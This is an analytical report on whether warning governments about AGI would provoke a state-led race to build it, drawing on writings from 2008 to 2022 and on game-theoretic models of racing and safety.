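# The fear that alerting governments to AGI would start a state-led race

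## What the argument claims and what would confirm it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does nearly all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. In the years before 2023, some people who feared AGI also feared telling governments about it. They reasoned that officials who learned how powerful AGI could be might try to build it before another country did. This report uses "the ignition argument" to mean the claim that alerting governments to AGI would start a race between states to build it.

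The fear is that warning governments about AGI would give them a motive to race for it. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, heard this worry from a friend. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly argue that a state unaware that AI could bring a decisive military advantage would have no motive to race. The facts that make the case for restraint would also interest a defence ministry, because a system that could overpower its makers could, if it obeyed them, overpower their enemies. Yet anyone who expects AGI to be dangerous has good reason to want governments involved, since they can bind every developer in a country and negotiate with other countries. Delay is also risky. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that by the time governments want to restrain AI they may no longer be able to, because the hardware has spread, algorithms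 have improved or someone has released a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Terms

A program that could do the desk work of an engineer, a lawyer and a biologist about as well as a good practitioner in each field would count as AGI, unlike even the strongest chess engine. Definitions differ in how much ability they require. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) requires AGI to match the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, whereas a few writers cited in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) think AGI has already arrived. A minister who promises to lead the world in AGI may therefore mean little more than building better chatbots.

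Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, such as a system that could do ten years of a laboratory's research in a week. Many writers expect it to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help build better AI, which could then do more of the research.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The United States in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs, is a possible but doubtful example. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7*, a post by KatjaGrace (2014) for an online reading group, one reader argued that the Americans could have used their monopoly to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its manufacturing capacity in 1941 and 1942. Katzke and Futerman set two conditions for superintelligence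 to give its holder such an advantage. Military capability would have to jump, since rivals can keep pace with gradual gains, and the jump would have to defeat nuclear deterrence. The prospect of a decisive advantage also gives a race its finishing line. GDP growth has no such line, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark that nobody speaks of a GDP race.

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information, such as the risk from publishing a lethal pathogen's genetic sequence. An attention hazard is the special case in which the harm comes from pointing others to an idea they could already have found. For example, if a country's public debate dwells on defence against viral attacks, an adversary may conclude that viruses make promising weapons. The ignition argument mostly concerns an attention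 hazard, since all-powerful machines have long been familiar from films, but further talk can still draw more attention to the idea. Bostrom also warns that people who discover a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is valuable.

### The five links and their tests

The ignition argument depends on five events happening in order: outsiders alert officials, officials come to believe that AGI could decide the balance of power, a state funds or directs a project to build it, a rival state responds in kind, and speed takes priority over safety. If each step had a 70 per cent chance once the step before it had happened, the whole sequence would have about a 17 per cent chance. That may still be far too high for someone who thinks the outcome could kill everyone, so the argument could persuade people who thought the sequence unlikely.

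| Link | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Warnings reach people who control budgets or forces before those people have a view of their own | Officials learn about AGI from their own staff, from companies selling it or from using the products |
| Official belief | Internal papers and budget requests name AGI or superintelligence as a route to military dominance | Officials hear the warning and treat it as a matter of jobs, fraud or science fiction |
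| State project | A government commits very large sums, or takes direction of laboratories, with AGI as the stated goal | Governments regulate, buy finished products or fund chips and general research |
| Rival's response | A second state starts or enlarges an AGI project after learning of the first, and because of it | The second state keeps to an older plan, pursues other aims or negotiates |
| Loss of safety | Officials drop or override precautions and give the rival as their reason | Precautions survive or grow stricter once the state steps in |

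Officials' statements about AI are easy to misread. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Vladimir Putin's remark that "whoever becomes the leader in AI will rule the world" as typical of zero-sum thinking. But the remark is about AI in general, and a government can agree with it while caring mainly about drones and exports. Katzke and Futerman distinguish wanting a general technological lead over China, which they took to be the dominant view in American politics in December 2024, from wanting to reach superintelligence first. Only wanting to reach superintelligence first fits the ignition argument. An alert can also fail because nobody believes it. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers without concrete evidence to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

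Spending is a rough measure of whether a state project exists. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, calculate that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each took about 0.4 per cent of American GDP at their peak, equivalent to some $80 billion a year for the United States in 2020. The Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year to build, and several countries shared the cost. Levin and Maas also look for strategic urgency. The project could take the form of covert support for private firms rather than a remote government laboratory, but it would need the money as well as the ambition. From 1983 to 1993 the American defence research agency DARPA pursued what Levin and Maas would now call AGI through its Strategic Computing Initiative, but it spent only about $100 million a year and badly misjudged how near the goal was.

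It is hard to show that a rival state is responding to another's AI spending, because both may be spending heavily for the sake of growth. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count an actor as racing only when its decisions about frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of reaching AGI before others. They saw no such race in July 2025, when governments were investing relatively little in cutting-edge systems, talent still moved between laboratories and countries, and developers still published the weights (the trained parameters, which let anyone run a model) of many frontier models. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, found less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race.

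A rival might start racing before a real project exists, though. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects the other to. Levin and Maas imagine officials who reason that if their own country can sprint to AGI, so can the other side, and who start at once to be safe. A false report of a foreign project could provoke the same response as a true one. The race narrative, the public claim that the United States and China are already racing to AGI or superintelligence, therefore matters because officials who believe it may start such a race.

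In this argument, racing reduces safety partly by giving researchers less time to learn from each generation of AI. If racing doubles the speed of development, a successor replaces each generation in half the time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that competition pulls staff and computing effort towards capability, and that a test revealing danger is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Races between companies could have the same effects, so confirming the link to states requires showing that their entry made safety worse than it already was under commercial pressure.

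### Company races and state-led races

In a state-led race, governments fund or direct efforts to reach AGI before a rival government does, whereas in a company race, firms compete for customers, investors and prestige. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts the lack of state involvement in AI with the history of nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. It also notes that centralising the work would not require literal nationalisation, though the practical result could be similar.

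Who sets the goal and the pace is therefore a better test of which kind of race is under way than ownership. A government that buys chatbots for its offices, or cuts regulation so that its firms can sell more, is supporting those firms in a race between companies. A government that sets a date for AGI, pays for the data centres and decides who may see the results is running a state project. Some cases fall in between, such as a government that talks of beating China but leaves every technical decision to the firms. Safety may well suffer in that case without any state project, which would support the fear about speed but not the ignition argument's account of what causes it.

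It is unclear whether a state-led race would be worse than a private one. Tomasik thought it could be better than a race among a dozen private developers, who might be unable to coordinate at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is more pessimistic, arguing that rivalry between states draws governments closer to frontier AI while mistrust blocks the verification that joint safeguards would need.

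### Three claims about cause

People who make the ignition argument often conflate three claims. The strongest is that the warning causes a race that states would otherwise have stayed out of. A more modest claim is that the warning brings forward a race that would happen anyway. The third is that governments would race whatever anyone said, because they would see the technology's power for themselves.

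Levin and Maas offer a mechanism that favours this last view. States hold back while AGI still needs theoretical breakthroughs, which money cannot produce on schedule. Their incentives flip once engineers can divide up the remaining problems and solve them in parallel. If that is right, officials can do little with an early warning and will hardly need one by the time they can act.

The practical advice depends on which claim is true. If warnings cause races, silence could prevent one. If warnings only hasten races, silence delays the race, but governments then come to AGI late and unprepared. If states would race regardless, silence has no benefit and gives up a chance to influence how they race. Levin and Maas faced a small version of this choice when they proposed measuring how close AGI is. They accepted that such measurements might be an information hazard but still preferred open inquiry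 to governments guessing in private.

The claims also predict different events. If a state project followed soon after a warning, in a country whose officials had shown no interest before, that would support the view that warnings cause or hasten races, though telling which would take further evidence about the government's earlier plans. If a project followed a striking demonstration of capability, that would suggest that officials had responded to the technology itself. Years of loud warnings with no state project would be strong evidence against the claim that warnings cause races and somewhat weaker evidence against the claim that they hasten them. The belief that governments will race regardless is the hardest of the three to refute, because its holders can always reply that AGI is not yet close enough.

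### The Manhattan Project as the standing comparison

A national AGI project is a government-funded or government-directed programme whose stated goal is to build AGI. Discussion of one nearly always turns to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb after scientists had alerted the government. That case seems to include an alert, officials who believed it and a state project. It also fits the argument for racing, which, as Katzke and Futerman observe, requires superintelligence to resemble nuclear weapons in being a single development that shifts the balance of power at once.

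Timing also matters in the comparison with the Manhattan Project. Levin and Maas argue that the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody yet knew how to divide the problem into parts. By 1942 physicists did know. Critics they cite object that the bomb programme was secret and coordinated while AI research was open, and that the basic science of AGI was much less mature than nuclear physics was just before the project. Levin and Maas conceded both points in 2020 but added that either could change. Private companies also already lead in AI, so "a Manhattan Project for AGI" can mean government spending, secrecy or a takeover of the leading laboratories, and a government could do any one without the others.

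### Kinds of evidence

Nobody can rerun history without the warnings, so all the evidence about their effect is indirect. Actions that require serious commitment deserve the most weight. Levin and Maas treat the behaviour of governments and laboratories as a clue to what they know privately. For example, an abrupt nationalist turn in research policy, or opaque new funding for private partners, may mean that a government thinks AGI is within reach. Speeches and strategy papers deserve less weight, because a politician can call something a race without committing to anything. Lobbying records are good evidence of who told officials what, but it is much harder to tell from them whether the officials believed it.

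Experiments can randomly assign who receives a warning, which historical studies cannot do, but participants risk nothing by their answers. Historical cases involve real decisions, but there are few of them and they concern a different technology. Formal models show what would follow if states were informed and rational in the way the modeller assumes, without testing whether actual officials are.

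The lack of evidence for a secret state project is also some evidence that none exists. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would probably be too large to keep secret, and Levin and Maas argued in 2020 that a hidden American or Chinese effort would at least have started persistent rumours. The lack of evidence is a weaker reason to rule out covert aid to private firms, which would create no new government laboratory for anyone to notice.

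## What was written and believed, 2008 to 2022

In 2009 competition between countries was already an objection to regulating AI. Several scholars had argued in print that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe, perhaps even human extinction, and some writers wanted rules to slow it down. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) reports that people who looked forward to the technology replied that such rules would fail because jurisdictions compete with one another. Some cited failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The paper, which Carl Shulman wrote with Stuart Armstrong for a conference on computing and philosophy in Spain, discusses how AI differs from the nuclear case.

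Shulman and Armstrong (2011) later gave a fuller account of why a state might race. Their argument rests on an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI. They thought drones and similar weapons mattered much less, because a country slightly behind in drones can still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones. An intelligence explosion could turn a lead of a few months into one of many technological generations. If it made research a hundred times faster, a country six months ahead would gain the equivalent of fifty years of ordinary progress before its rival began. A six-month lead is historically normal. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, and Britain took seven years despite being a partner in the project.

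A government that understood this might launch what Shulman and Armstrong called an "AI Manhattan Project" to gain a period of sole access to advanced AI. They expected such a race to be dangerous because more computing power would let AI systems work faster or in greater numbers than people could supervise in detail. Every country would also share the risk of an accident while the winner kept most of the benefit, so the powers least worried about the risk would tend to lead. There was little historical evidence on whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon for the sake of safety. Nobody had to make that choice during the Manhattan Project, because its physicists calculated that a bomb was extremely unlikely to set the atmosphere alight.

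Shulman and Armstrong concluded that states had more to gain from a treaty on AI than from one on nuclear weapons, but would find it harder to agree on one. Inspectors would have to monitor researchers and computers across whole countries, and a state that cheated might become too powerful to punish. This analysis could support telling governments early, since such a treaty would take years to negotiate, or not telling them at all, since it would probably fail. Shulman and Armstrong published it openly, and their 2011 abstract does not mention that publishing might encourage a race.

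### The cadets at West Point

In a footnote to a 2010 paper, the philosopher David Chalmers described discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Tomasik quotes the footnote. Someone asked whether the armed forces or another part of the government might try to prevent the creation of human-level AI, or of the more capable systems Chalmers called AI+. The consensus was that they would not, because prevention would only make it more likely that a foreign power built such systems first. Chalmers added that one might expect an arms race once people understood what an intelligence explosion could do.

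These military people had heard about the danger and still opposed stopping, which is roughly what the ignition argument predicts. But they were answering a question about prevention, and an officer can oppose a ban on AI research without wanting the government to fund a crash programme. Chalmers himself took the further step to an arms race. He gives no numbers in the footnote and does not say whether anyone suggested a treaty. Cadets also do not set policy. The conversation is weak evidence about what a government would do, though it shows how readily the participants thought of a foreign rival.

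### Tomasik and his friend

The clearest early statement of the fear is in the December 2013 essay where Tomasik passed on a friend's warning. Tomasik already believed that governments would probably end up controlling advanced AI. He thought the world's powerful militaries would not leave such research in private hands indefinitely unless they were very naive. He expected the American military to confiscate the work from Google or Facebook at some point, if it was not secretly ahead of them by then. He allowed for exceptions if AI improved too suddenly for anyone to react, or if its developers stayed hidden or moved to a country that would protect them. In a later revision he quoted Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who expected governments to outspend any private company once they became serious about superhuman AI.

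The friend argued that if the idea of an AI arms race became widely known, governments might take it more seriously and start the race earlier, leaving less time to prepare and to research how to make AI friendly to human interests. Tomasik expected governments to take over anyway, so silence could at best delay the race, and the essay does not estimate by how long.

Tomasik's gut feeling was that the danger was small. He gave five reasons:

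- The basic idea is hard to contain, because governments and filmgoers already know about super-powerful AI.
- Governments cannot develop verification measures or restrictions without knowing what technology they are dealing with.
- Governments that consider the problem decades ahead are more likely to cooperate and less likely to panic, because they can see that talks have time to work before they lose much ground.
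- People who analyse military arms races rarely worry about discussing them in public.
- Describing a possible race makes a more persuasive case for global governance than a general appeal for harmony does.

The argument that films had made the idea familiar does not address the friend's worry, which was that governments would take it seriously. Tomasik himself saw a problem with relying on the habits of risk analysts, since any who thought public discussion dangerous would have kept quiet. The argument from time is better, but it assumed that strong AI was decades away and that most research was public, so that a country lost little by waiting. Anyone who spoke freely in 2013 for that reason would have had to reconsider once laboratories became more secretive or AGI seemed close.

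Three of Tomasik's reasons also assume that governments would use what they learned to cooperate, and he quoted two writers who doubted this. Ted Greenwood argued in 1986 that no arms control agreement had ever inhibited a technological change that the United States wanted and was able to pursue at the time. John McGinnis wrote in 2010 that international institutions could not verify a ban on AI-driven weapons. If they were right, alerting governments would bring much less benefit, and even a small risk of hastening a race might outweigh it.

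Tomasik still took the friend's warning seriously enough to suggest that, if talk of AI arms races proved too dangerous, people could promote international cooperation on other grounds without explaining why. He also referred to the unilateralist's curse, a problem described by Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg. When many people can each take an action alone, the person who most underestimates its risks may decide for everyone. If ten people hold the same secret, and each independently has a one in ten chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish, the chance that at least one publishes it is about 65 per cent. Anyone considering publication therefore has a reason to consult others first. For the same reason, a policy of silence among a large group will probably not last.

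The military argument was already in print. One commenter on Tomasik's post quoted his own book, *Singularity Rising*, which said that an obedient superintelligence would give a country control of everything and be far more useful militarily than atomic weapons. Two months before the essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had presented a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first AI. In that model, according to the abstract reposted as *AI arms race*, more information could increase the danger.

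### Bostrom on how governments would find out

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom, who had defined information hazards in 2011, predicted how governments would come to notice AI. Carrigan quotes the passage in *Nick Bostrom’s curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI*. Bostrom wrote that intelligence agencies did not seem to be looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because almost nobody thought superintelligence was imminent. He expected them to start monitoring researchers if it became common for prestigious scientists to believe that superintelligence might be very near. A state could then promptly nationalise any project that made enough progress. If political elites took the risk seriously, they might regulate or outlaw civilian work in sensitive areas. He allowed that a ban might exempt specially authorised institutions, which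 could leave room for a state programme.

In this account, governments respond to scientific opinion, and a few worried outsiders could do little to hold that opinion back. Most of the people who argued that alerting governments would start a race lacked the prestige of leading AI researchers, so their silence would have mattered less than what those researchers said in public.

Carrigan considers the passage politically naive, especially in assuming that technology firms were not already closely tied to the national security system. If he is right, officials could learn about AI through contracts and shared staff, and there might never be a single moment when governments are alerted that anyone could postpone. But close ties would not show that the agencies believed in superintelligence, because an agency can buy a firm's software for years without thinking that the firm's research might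 decide the balance of power.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguished kinds of disclosure that the ignition argument tends to treat as one. Openness about capabilities, meaning what AI can do now and how soon it will do more, might make nationalisation more likely, because a government could see when and where to step in. Openness about the underlying science and code might make it less likely, because research would spread across many groups and countries and be harder to seize. He also thought openness about capabilities would help societies prepare, though in some models it could make a race worse.

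The same paper explains why a close race could be harmful. Suppose the controls for a finished AI system need six more months of work. A developer with a long lead can wait, but in a tight race, waiting would let someone less careful take the lead. With enough competitors, at least one will probably be willing to go ahead without the controls. This applies to both companies and states. Bostrom noted that some people might respond by telling only selected audiences, such as technical experts and political elites, while supporters of direct democracy would object that the stakes were too high to leave the matter to insiders. He did not settle the dispute, and he called his conclusions tentative.

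### Levin and Maas on the runway

As AI improved, the question became when governments would find a crash programme worth paying for. Levin and Maas expected states to hold back until money could buy progress. They called the period when a huge engineering effort could build AGI within several years the "runway". Researchers would reach it once they had a list of sub-problems whose solutions would together produce AGI, knew roughly how much an extra unit of computing power or data would improve performance, and could try several approaches in parallel with quick feedback.

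They thought the runway most probably still lay ahead. But they allowed that AI might already be on it, in which case larger versions of systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year, would eventually become AGI. They also allowed that a runway might never appear, because one cheap and unexpected discovery would make existing technology sufficient. Massive state spending would then have little effect on when AGI arrived.

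The runway idea implies that the calm of 2020 was poor evidence about the future. It was easy for governments to support cooperation on AI while AGI seemed remote, because they gave up little by doing so. People working on AI governance might wrongly infer that states that held back in the near term would continue to do so. Levin and Maas thought that once a sprint looked feasible, even states with no wish to dominate others would feel pressure to compete.

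They argued for openly measuring how near the runway was, despite the information hazard, partly because of the risk of a race. If democracies missed the signs, an authoritarian power might sprint to AGI in secret. A shared measure would help democracies judge whether a rival had started, and might encourage a joint effort to stop it. They judged that these benefits probably outweighed the hazard. The measure would calm governments if it showed that AGI was still far off, but if it showed that the runway had begun, every capable state would learn at once that it was time to sprint.

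### The argument in 2022

By August 2022, many people working on AI policy feared a race above all, though much of the discussion was about companies. They hoped that one careful team would gain a clear lead and take its time over safety. They believed a public campaign against AI companies would most harm those that cared about such criticism, then thought to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might give the lead to Facebook or China. People used invented dates to ask whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

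People now used foreign competition mainly as an argument against slowing down. Those who discussed heavy American regulation worried more that China would be free of it than that Washington would take notice and start racing. An agreement with China seemed very hard to reach, although some policy specialists asked whether it was harder than the technical problem of making AI safe. The objection resembles the one Shulman had reported in 2009.

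The older fear persisted. One contributor to an online debate thought that if the White House came to share DeepMind's or OpenAI's view of AGI, it would not hesitate to start a second Manhattan Project. The same writer expected public demonstrations of AI's abilities to draw in many more actors over time. On that view, keeping quiet could at most delay a state project.

### How far the fear governed conduct

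The best first-hand evidence comes from Tomasik, whose fear led him to consult people and choose his audience, though he still published. When a commenter teased him for publicising an idea that he had said might be better kept quiet, he replied that he had first discussed whether to post it in two private conversations. The consensus was that sharing it on LessWrong, a forum where people worried about AI often met, would do more good than harm. But he wanted careful agreement before anyone made a concerted effort to take the idea to government circles. He was not sure that such an effort would be harmful, since it might help to restrain private developers.

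Later testimony is less direct. One researcher, who left the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the successor to the institute where Shulman had worked) around 2017, recalled that it had felt fraught even to suggest on LessWrong that outsiders might recognise the danger and be worth working with. Another participant disagreed, saying that people suggested coordination all the time. He thought the open question was what outsiders would do once they understood the danger, and said that many seemed to start building AI.

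Another participant in that exchange came closer to arguing that alerting governments would start a race. This participant admired many people in government but was nervous about plans that depended on persuading them, because people seemed to grasp the importance of powerful AI more easily than its danger and might then do something harmful. The participant cited OpenAI, whose founders had hoped to reduce the danger by making AGI available to everyone. This is testimony that fear of a bad reaction discouraged outreach, but the example concerns a company, and a state crash programme was only one of the reactions to worry about.

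Others gave different reasons for staying out of politics, and fear of provoking governments into a race does not stand out in their accounts. One person who had been pessimistic about policy work from about 2018 to 2021 said the main objection had been that no policy seemed likely to help. The same person was uneasy about colleagues who sought positions of power without knowing what they would do with them. In 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a popular subject, people in the field discussed why they had no public campaign ready. Some said the field had been tiny and consisted mostly of computer scientists with no particular talent for publicity. Others said that proposals would have gone out of date every couple of years, or that they had expected public interest to grow gradually. Some early thinkers had expected AI to surpass human ability so suddenly that politics would hardly matter, and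 some had so little faith in public debate that they discouraged others from entering it.

Having no policy to propose and fearing a race may have reinforced each other. Someone who briefed an official without a proposal might have conveyed little except that the technology was powerful, which was the message most likely to start a race. A workable treaty to propose would have given them a better reason to take that risk. It may therefore be impossible, even for the people who kept quiet, to say which of the two reasons stopped them.

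Not everyone stayed away from government. Jason Matheny, who had published a 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction, co-chaired the task force behind the US government's 2016 strategic plan for AI research. He later founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre in Washington. One reader found federal reports on AI from 2016 and 2017 a strange mixture of talk about ordinary technological change and the end of life on Earth. The reader wondered whether the writers had played down the danger for fear of starting an arms race, but thought it more likely that they had not really taken in what they were writing. Much of the evidence for deliberate silence consists of similar guesses about motive.

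The record is thin because a decision not to brief a politician rarely produces a document, and Tomasik never named the friend whose warning he passed on. In 2022, someone who asked AI policy specialists about their plan might hear that somebody else was probably working on it or that it might be secret, and an outsider could not tell a secret plan from no plan. The most useful evidence would be private discussions at the organisations that chose which work to fund and whom to brief. These include Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research group at Oxford. Their published work shows what they thought about races but contains much less about whom they decided not to tell. The participants' recollections come from people who chose to join online arguments, often years later, and those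 who did little at the time may prefer to remember their inaction as a strategy.

On this evidence, the fear made some people careful about their audience, but many of those who avoided politics probably did so mainly for other reasons. Any caution about governments did not extend to companies. Bostrom thanked all three founders of DeepMind for comments and discussion in his 2017 paper, and people worried about AI safety helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

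## What formal models say about information and racing

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, published in *AI & Society* in 2016, information about how capable each competitor is raises the danger. Officials could learn that AGI matters without learning how capable any competitor is, so the result supports the ignition argument less than it seems to.

### How the model works

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which represents its skill and resources, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete precautions. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

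Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmity above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The teams settle at a Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice. In practice they might get there gradually, as each team reduces its precautions a little in response to the others.

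Suppose that two teams know each other's capability and that the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can overtake it only by dropping to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to the rival, the chance that its AI works. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, where e is the share of a safe AI's value that the rival loses if the leader builds it instead. The two are equal when s = D/e, so at that level the rival has no reason to overtake. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of D/e, or complete safety if D is at least as large as e.

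A lead of 0.2 equals the speed a team would gain by giving up a fifth of all possible precautions. With that lead and an enmity of 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, it can maintain a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. The rival in this milder race would have to cut its own safety to 0.2 to draw level. Its payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win.

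### When more information raises the danger

These examples assume that every team knows every team's capability. Armstrong and colleagues compared that case with two others, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where no team knows even that. In all three, capabilities fall at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams tend to differ widely in capability, so cutting corners seldom changes who wins. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

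| Enmity and maximum capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Complete ignorance about who is ahead is never worse for safety than having some information. A team that cannot tell whether it is ahead or behind has little reason to think that a small cut in safety would change the result, but the cut would certainly make its own victory more dangerous.

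When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks because they expect to lose otherwise. But a weak team can win only if every other team is weak too, which is unlikely when capabilities vary widely. When teams also know each other's capabilities, a strong team takes risks too if its nearest rival is close behind. Close races are more common than races with only weak teams, so full information is more dangerous than private information when skill matters a great deal. When skill matters little and enmity is low, private information can be more dangerous, as in the table's second row.

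Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested encouraging teams to share what they know when capability matters little and enmity is low, and to guard it when capability matters a lot or enmity is high. They also noted that secrecy could damage the trust teams would need to reach an agreement.

### What an alert could change

Alerting a government might add a competitor. With e = 1 and μ = 2, a third team raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 33 per cent under complete ignorance, from 33 to 50 per cent when teams know only their own capability, and from 42 to 53 per cent under full information. But a government that merged its country's laboratories into one project would reduce the number of teams, and Armstrong and colleagues thought encouraging mergers was the most useful step anyone could take to reduce it.

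It might also raise enmity. Two companies competing for customers may not much mind each other's success, but two states would mind very much if they expected the winner to dominate the loser. In the worked example, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 increased the chance of disaster from 60 to 80 per cent, though neither team became more capable.

Alerting governments could widen or narrow the leader's advantage, depending on which side was alarmed. If public money tripled the lead from 0.2 to 0.6, then with an enmity of 1 the chance of disaster would fall from 80 to 40 per cent. If a crash programme by the other side instead cut the lead to 0.05, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. If the alert reached both sides, the lead might not change.

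The model's result about information is the easiest to misread. Every team in the model already knows what winning is worth and how dangerous the technology is. A minister who hears that AGI could decide the balance of power learns what winning is worth, but nothing about how far any rival has got. The result would apply if the same briefing included a credible estimate that a foreign laboratory was six months behind, and it might also apply if the briefing showed officials how to build AGI. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI researchers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, the safest case in the model, because they knew their resources but not how hard AI was or which route would lead there. Ending that ignorance would make the race less safe.

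### Races in which luck matters

In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the higher score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add chance, using a number, m, for how decisive a lead is. A state whose score is 0.2 higher than its rival's wins about 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and about 88 per cent when m is 10. As m grows without limit, their results under full information become those of the 2013 model, including the rule that the leader can maintain a safety level of D/e.

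Less decisive races are generally safer, because a state gains little by skimping on safety if luck will probably decide the winner. Luck also changes the effect of information. In one simulation with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge when m was above about 6, a level at which a lead of 0.2 wins roughly 77 per cent of the time, and safer when m was lower. States that can see they are evenly matched restore their precautions quickly once luck begins to matter, while states that only suspect they are behind have less reason to do so.

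This suggests that the same disclosure could help early in a race and do harm late in it. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the American and British governments were confident enough to forecast how long the work would take. On this account, a report on a rival's progress might calm officials while AGI is far off and alarm them when it is near. A warning that AGI is close and that the way to build it is known could also make the race seem more decisive than it is.

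In the missile race of the 1950s, bad information about a rival led the United States to build faster. Soviet leaders boasted about their missiles, apparently hoping that the Americans would give up, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the Americans discovered that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to their 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast this with the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which revealed a real Soviet achievement and showed that the race was close. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases show governments speeding up when they thought they were behind. They are weaker evidence about safety, because they concern the number of missiles and the date of a launch, while the model concerns the chance of an accident.

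Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster, as a badly controlled AI in any country might. Each state then takes fewer precautions, because the benefit of precautions depends partly on what the other state does. If enmity is at its maximum and the two states contribute equally to the danger, states that know neither their own capability nor their rival's may choose half the level of safety they otherwise would.

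Modellers disagree about whether a longer lead always makes a race safer. It does in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a state that is well behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up, as long as it is not very capable or the rivalry is only moderate. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a 2021 model by Stafford and others in which a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. If that model is right, a government project that extended its country's lead over a bitter enemy might increase the risk.

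None of this shows that an alert would start a race. The teams that Armstrong and colleagues describe are already competing. Emery-Xu and colleagues take each state's budget, and so its entry into the race, as given, but acknowledge that a state free to choose its budget might do best to stay out, as most countries have done with nuclear weapons. These models therefore address the last link of the ignition argument, the loss of safety, and assume the state project that the alert is supposed to cause.

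### Whether racing is a prisoner's dilemma

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) comes closer to modelling the decision to race. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one will build AGI and receive a benefit A, while the other receives a smaller benefit B. If the countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than a half. Both countries lose c if either accelerates, because a disaster would harm everyone.

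Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x) × (A − B), which the country has to weigh against c. For example, if A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3, the gain is 12. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of the countries when the danger is small and when it is large.

| What the countries do | Value if c = 5 | Value if c = 20 |
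|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 70 | 70 |
| This country alone accelerates | 77 | 62 |
| The rival alone accelerates | 53 | 38 |
| Both accelerate | 65 | 50 |

When c is 5, the country does better by accelerating, no matter what its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both accelerate and end up with 65 instead of 70. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 20, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. If it expects the rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating, because the common danger will then exist anyway. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

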